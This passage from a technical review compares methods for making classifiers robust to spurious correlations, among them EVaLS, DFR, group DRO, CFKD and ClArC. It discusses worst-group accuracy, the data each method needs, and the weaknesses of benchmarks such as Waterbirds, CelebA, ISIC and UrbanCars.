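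EVaLS uses the second half to choose k. An existing algorithm, EIIL, splits these examples into two "environments" so that the ERM model's predictions relate to the labels very differently in one than in the other. EVaLS then divides each environment by class, which gives four sets in a two-class task, and selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worst set.

Suppose that in some class, model A correctly classifies 98% of the majority group and 60% of the minority group, while model B correctly classifies 92% and 85%.

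| Minority share of the data | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 91.7% | A |
| 11% | 93.8% | 91.2% | A |
| 40% | 82.8% | 89.2% | B |

If the class as a whole has an 11% minority, A scores higher in ordinary validation. If the class is split into one environment with a minority share of 40% and another with 5%, both models do worst in the first, and B scores higher there. B wins only if the worst environment has a minority share above 19%. On datasets with a spurious correlation, Ghaznavi and colleagues report an average difference of 28.7 percentage points between the minority shares of a class's two environments. Even a crude split worked to some extent in several cases, with examples divided by whether a randomly initialised linear layer classifies them correctly.

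EVaLS still needs class labels for the held-out data. It also needs environments that differ enough in their mix of groups, and whether they do depends on the ERM model. If the model's errors have little to do with the spurious feature, splitting the data by its predictions will not separate the groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat MultiNLI and CivilComments as cases of imbalance rather than spurious correlation, and for these datasets they offer EVaLS-GL, a variant that uses group labels to select the model.

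Relying on group labels can even reduce robustness when they cover only some of the spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues showed this with images that had a CIFAR-10 photograph on top and a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing below. The photograph determines the class label, and both the colour and the type of the lower picture correlate with that label. Only the type has group labels. Methods that used these group labels less were more robust to the two spurious features together. Balancing the known groups does not by itself break the correlation with colour.

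A simpler criterion is accuracy on the worst class, which needs only class labels. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark study by Yang and colleagues that found this criterion surprisingly effective when the groups are unknown. It should work best when the worst group makes up a large part of its class. On CelebA, blond men are only 6% of blond people, so a large change in accuracy on blond men barely changes accuracy on the whole class.

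*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs group labels only for the validation data, which it uses to fit the last layer, tune its penalty and select the model. It measures how much closer each training example's feature vector is to the mean of its own class than to the nearest mean of another class, and splits the examples at the median. Training then continues with a penalty that favours features whose relation to the label is the same in both halves. Afterwards ProME fits a group-balanced last layer to each saved version of the feature extractor and keeps the version with the highest resulting WGA. Selecting after retraining makes sense, because WGA before retraining is a poor predictor of WGA after it. Wang and colleagues report an average WGA of 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Most of the baseline results come from earlier publications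 with their own protocols, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

| Method | Held-out class labels | Group labels for fitting the last layer | Group labels for choosing settings or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | All | None | None, if the settings are fixed |
| SELF by disagreement | Only the selected examples | None | A small validation set |
| AFR | All | None | A small validation set |
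| EVaLS | All | None | None, if the environments differ enough |
| GSR | All | Yes, to set the example weights | Yes |
| DFR | All | Yes | Yes |
| ProME | All | Yes | Yes, including the choice of feature extractor |

A developer with no group labels at all can use class-balanced retraining or EVaLS but cannot measure the resulting WGA. Accuracy on an inferred environment is an average over the groups in it, so it can rank two models correctly and still be higher than their accuracy on the minority. In the example above, model A's accuracy is 82.8% on the worst environment but only 60% on the minority.

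## Which fixes hold up across benchmarks?

Most comparisons of these methods come from researchers who proposed one of them and chose the datasets, tuning and rival methods. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* concludes that researchers rarely compare similar methods, because separate communities develop them under different names and with different assumptions about the available data. Broader comparisons find that retraining the last layer helps, but only for some kinds of imbalance and only with suitable retraining data.

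### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. Every method got the same tuning budget of 16 random settings per dataset, and the researchers reran the best setting with three random seeds. They separate four ways in which training data can differ from test data:

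- Spurious correlation (SC): an attribute, such as the background, goes with the label in training but not in testing.
- Attribute imbalance (AI): some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance (CI): some classes are much rarer than others.
- Attribute generalisation (AG): the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

The main results use no group labels for training or for choosing settings. Methods that need groups treat each class as a group instead, so group DRO minimises the loss on the worst class and DFR balances the classes. The table gives WGA in percent for six of the methods. Classifier retraining is the cRT method of Kang and colleagues.

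| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | Class reweighting | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Classifier retraining | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | SC, AI, CI | 69.1 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | SC, CI | 57.6 | 69.6 | 48.3 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays) | SC, AI, CI | 50.1 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | SC | 82.1 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
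| CheXpert (X-rays) | AI, CI | 41.7 | 73.7 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments | AI, CI | 63.2 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 61.5 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | CI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| MultiNLI | AI | 66.4 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | AI | 68.6 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | AI, CI, AG | 35.0 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
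| ImageNetBG | AG | 76.8 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| Living17 (animals) | AG | 27.7 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| Average | | 59.9 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.2 |

DFR and classifier retraining have the highest average WGA. DFR's average gain of 6.3 points over ERM comes entirely from Waterbirds, CelebA, CXRMultisite and CheXpert. On the other eight datasets, it averages 0.6 points below ERM. On CheXpert, class reweighting during ordinary training comes within about two points of DFR, so most of the gain there comes from balancing the classes and does not require retraining the last layer separately.

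DFR's lead also depends on Waterbirds. Without that dataset, DFR averages 64.2%, behind classifier retraining at 65.1%. Its 89.0% on Waterbirds is what one would expect if DFR fits the new layer to validation images, as Kirichenko and colleagues intended, because balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation set also balances its groups.

Yang and colleagues also balanced the data separately for the feature extractor and the classifier. The table shows the change in WGA relative to ERM, in points, averaged over the datasets dominated by each kind of shift.

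| What is balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Training of the classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The first column is consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that robust training mainly improves the last layer. Yang and colleagues take the other columns as evidence that ERM's features are good enough only for certain shifts. This is plausible for attribute generalisation, since a network may have learned nothing that carries over to animals or backgrounds absent from its training data. However, training the feature extractor on balanced data did not help there either.

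The evidence is weaker for attribute imbalance. The gain of 1.1 points is small, and the zero gain for the classifier is partly due to the missing group labels. On MultiNLI, for example, class balancing changes nothing, whereas DFR with group labels raised WGA by about nine points in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Yang and colleagues also tested how much worst-group accuracy (WGA) a developer loses by choosing models without group labels. On six datasets, they compared the model each criterion selects with the one with the highest test WGA.

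| Selection criterion | Average loss of WGA | Loss on CelebA | Loss on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 points | 30.9 points |

Across all methods, replacing worst-group with worst-class accuracy on the validation set lowered average WGA by less than two points. Group labels for the training data mattered more, but only for methods designed to use them, such as group DRO.

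A loss of two points is small compared with the failures these methods are meant to repair, but large compared with the differences between good methods, since the seven best averages in the main comparison all lie between 64.2% and 66.2%. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence for the broad advantage of a balanced classifier than for any exact ranking.

WGA also doesn't measure precision, the share of a class's predictions that are right, and precision matters for rare conditions. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision. Suppose 20 of 1,000 men are blond, as in CelebA. A classifier that finds 10 of them and wrongly labels 10 other men blond has 50% accuracy on blond men and 50% precision. One that finds 17 but wrongly labels 98 others blond has 85% accuracy on blond men but 15% precision. In a test for a rare disease, those 98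 errors would be false positives.

### Eight minority images

Most benchmarks provide far more minority examples for retraining and tuning than a developer with little data would have. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods under harsher conditions. Four of its five datasets have only 800 training and 200 validation images, and each has two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of images, and each of the two minority groups has 8 training and 2 validation images. The asymmetric version has only one minority group of that size. The validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set, unlike in Waterbirds.

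There are five tasks, two of them medical. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. Two tasks use CelebA faces. In one, the label is smiling and the spurious feature is the opacity of an added watermark. In the other, the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue with or without breast cancer, and the colour cast of each image reveals which hospital it came from. Follicles has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth but doesn't define it. Its groups are larger, with at least 93 training images each.

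Besides DFR and group DRO, the study covers three methods based on explanations of a network's decisions. P-ClArC estimates the direction in which a network's internal activations change with the spurious feature, then removes the component along that direction from every image's activations. RR-ClArC estimates the same direction but continues training with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to changes along it. Both need labels for the spurious feature.

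Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each photograph just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then decides whether the true class has changed. If a watermark has become more opaque but the person still isn't smiling, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data. Such images mostly belong to the minority groups because the network relied on the watermark. CFKD then refits the last layer on the enlarged dataset.

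The table gives WGA in percent, with true group labels for the methods that need them. The last row gives Delzer and Bender's main measure, the average accuracy over all groups, averaged over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
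| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
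| Mean WGA | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |
| Mean accuracy over groups | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Delzer and Bender call CFKD the most consistently effective method. It has the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) on only four. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered WGA, and they could not determine why because they lacked the expertise to judge the generated tissue images.

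They are not neutral judges of CFKD, because Bender was first author of the 2023 paper that introduced it and both worked on a 2025 follow-up. The comparison also gives CFKD information that no other method receives. Its teacher, which stands in for a human expert, is a network trained on a version of the data with equally large groups. CFKD generates four altered images for each training and validation image, so an expert would have to judge 4,000 altered images for every 1,000 originals. Labelling the originals by group would take only 1,000 judgements, but the developer would already have to know the spurious feature, which CFKD does not require.

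DFR and group DRO, however, were tested under unfavourable conditions. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network already trained with ERM, although Sagawa and colleagues designed it to replace ERM. They gave DFR no held-out data so that all methods would use the same images. Their DFR continued training the old last layer on 32 training images, eight per group, most of which the network already classified correctly with high confidence. On such images the shared error signal σ(−m) is close to zero, so the weights barely change. The Follicles results support this explanation. There, the network had misclassified 18% of the 372 images used for DFR, and DFR reached the highest WGA of all the methods.

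In Delzer and Bender's experiments, CFKD raised WGA on symmetric Squares to 88.3%, compared with 4.8% for DFR, although both methods started from the same network and changed only its last layer. The features were evidently good enough, and DFR lacked the examples to reweight them. This counts against their further suggestion that DFR fails on simple tasks such as Squares because it can change only the last layer.

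### Selecting a model with two images

With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on half of the group has a one-in-four chance of classifying both images correctly. If a developer tries many settings, some poor models will look perfect by luck. This affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because Delzer and Bender searched many settings for each. On the asymmetric version of the blond-hair task, they used validation accuracy to choose where to apply P-ClArC and picked the first layer, but the sixth would have given better test results.

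Developers often have no group labels either. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap of the regions that influenced each prediction and groups images with similar heatmaps. SpRAy recovered the groups almost perfectly on Squares but could not recover gender in the blond-hair task. On the symmetric smiling task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. Automatic clustering rarely gave usable labels, so the researchers drew most clusters by hand. On Follicles, inferred labels reduced RR-ClArC's average group accuracy from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

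The study trains only one network per dataset, always a ResNet-18 from random weights, so its exact ranking of the fixes is uncertain. But it also shows that there can be too few minority images for fitting and for model selection, which would affect any method that needs such images for both.

### Skin images and pasted patches

A higher WGA can also be hard to interpret on medical images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied DFR to ISIC, where the task is to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant images do. The researchers filled this missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images, 60 in the validation set and 479 in the test set.

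| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) on lesion images from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they measure the group on which ERM does worst. WGA usually means the lowest accuracy in any group for the model being evaluated. By that definition it rises only to 77.7%, because the worst group after DFR is benign lesions without a patch. On Waterbirds, where the same study largely reproduced the published gain, the two definitions give similar results (92.6% by theirs and 91.3% by the usual one).

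Activation maps, which show the image regions that contribute to a prediction, suggest that the retrained classifier still uses patches. In some images, its map highlights the patch, though less than the lesion. Some entries of the final vector respond to the lesion when it appears alone and switch to the patch when one is present. DFR kept several of these mixed entries even though it set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero. The maps show only a few selected images, and the researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

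If ERM treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, its accuracy on malignant lesions should have fallen when patches were pasted onto them, but it stayed at about 65%. After DFR, accuracy is 13 points higher on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without one. The new last layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches, which occur only on malignant lesions in the validation and test sets. If so, the balanced data contain a spurious feature of their own. Pasting patches onto benign images by the same method would test this.

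### Several shortcuts at once

Balancing data for one spurious feature does nothing about the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car in the middle, a background landscape and another object on the right. The label is the type of car, either urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The training set has 4,000 images per class, according to the paper's supplement, so neither matches in only 10 images per class.

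By the max-margin argument, removing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. Suppose the car type has a scale of 1 and the two shortcuts, the background and the object, each have a scale of 5. The classifier with the smallest weights that gives the common images a margin of 1 gets 0.49 of that margin from each shortcut and 0.02 from the car type. If a developer deletes the background from the feature vector and refits the classifier, the object supplies 0.96 and the car type 0.04.

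| Images | Margin with both shortcuts | Margin after deleting the background |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the background is unusual | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Only the object is unusual | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| Both are unusual | −0.96 | −0.92 |

The correction makes the classifier wrong on every image in which only the object is unusual. WGA doesn't register the change, because it is 0% before and after. For this reason, Li and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy separately for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, and both. (The example ignores the rare images during fitting, which would pull the weights back towards the car.)

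Removing one shortcut does not always strengthen the other. With only the two shortcuts as features, logistic regression would give each a margin of log 19, or 2.94, whether or not the other was available, because they are independent given the label. The effect arises when features can substitute for each other in fitting the same examples. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a theory of when this happens. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves the interaction for future work.

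Li and colleagues report that many methods for combating shortcuts reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut but increase its reliance on another. They also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, while those in the validation set have none. When they added a similar watermark to all validation images, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

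A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which discourage the use of texture, gained 52 points on cartons. By this measure it relied more on the watermark, although its overall accuracy fell less, by 17.3 points. Larger pretraining datasets reduced the problem but did not remove it. CLIP models without any training on ImageNet still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, probably because watermarked cartons also occur in web-scale training data.

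Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which alters images to target each known shortcut. The developer must know the types of shortcut but need not label them in each image. The method would not correct a shortcut the developer did not suspect, and even constructed datasets can contain one. When Delzer and Bender clustered their heatmaps, some clusters corresponded to a black bar that appeared in only one Camelyon17 class, and others to the background colour in the blond-hair images. They had no labels for these features, so their scores do not measure whether a correction made the network rely on them more.

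### What weakens the benchmarks

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining uses the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues found that retraining beats ERM under this condition. UrbanCars also has a better-balanced validation set, and in ISIC the researchers created the balance themselves. A developer who sets aside a random part of the training data doesn't have this advantage. Pretraining can also inflate a method's results on Waterbirds, since ImageNet contains many of the same birds.

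CivilComments is effectively two benchmarks because it can be grouped in two ways. After ERM and DFR, WGA is 70.1% with 16 groups and 78.8% with four, a larger gap than most of those between methods. Yang and colleagues keep the eight identities separate, and their smallest group contains 0.7% of the training comments.

Tuning with group labels can make a method appear to need less information than it does. Just Train Twice reaches a WGA of about 81% on CelebA in publications that tune it on a group-labelled validation set. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without such labels, it reached 48.3%, nine points below ERM. Tuning may not explain the whole gap, since removing group labels from validation lowered WGA by less than two points on average across methods. Differences in implementation could account for the rest.

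Wrong labels matter more for WGA than for average accuracy, because the worst group is usually small. Delzer and Bender note that the attribute labels in CelebA are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. The minority group in their blond-hair test set has 165 images, so ten wrong labels would limit a perfect classifier to 94% on that group. With 165 images, a measured accuracy of around 50% also has a sampling margin of error of about 8 points, so the difference between RR-ClArC and CFKD on the symmetric version of this task (55.8% against 52.1%) is too small to be meaningful.

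These weaknesses affect the ranking of methods more than the finding that retraining the last layer on balanced data can repair some networks. A method's rank can change with the validation set, how the groups are defined, and which labels are available for tuning.

### Methods by the information they need

The table lists what each of the main methods requires and how it performed in tests by researchers who did not propose it. The exception is CFKD, whose only test here involves one of its inventors. These comparisons do not include newer methods such as SELF, AFR and EVaLS, which try to do without most group labels, so the evidence for those still comes mainly from the researchers who proposed them.

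| Method | Information needed | Cost | Conditions in which it worked or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training | Class labels | About the same as ERM | Helped on CheXpert and CelebA, little on Waterbirds (Yang and colleagues); can collapse in long training (LaBonte and colleagues) |
| Classifier retraining with balanced classes | Class labels | A short second stage on frozen features | Helped with class imbalance and spurious correlation; no gain on average for unseen attributes (Yang and colleagues) |
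| Just Train Twice | Class labels; group labels for tuning | About three times the training time of ERM | Almost no average gain over ERM without group labels (Yang and colleagues) |
| DFR | Group labels for a held-out set | Minutes, once the feature vectors exist | Worked with balanced held-out images (Le and colleagues); weak with 32 reused training images (Delzer and Bender) |
| Group DRO | Group labels for the training and validation sets | Under 5% more time per pass than ERM | Reached about 91% on Waterbirds and CelebA with early stopping (Izmailov and colleagues); moderate gains when applied after training (Delzer and Bender) |
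| P-ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature in some images | One or two minutes per setting, with many settings to try | Raised WGA on all nine small datasets, by between 0.6 and 53 points (Delzer and Bender) |
| RR-ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature in some images | Up to twice the time of ERM per pass, with many settings to try | Larger gains than P-ClArC on average, but unstable with inferred labels (Delzer and Bender) |
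| CFKD | A teacher who can judge altered images | The highest, with an image generator and four altered images per original | Best average on small datasets, with one clear failure; no independent test (Delzer and Bender) |
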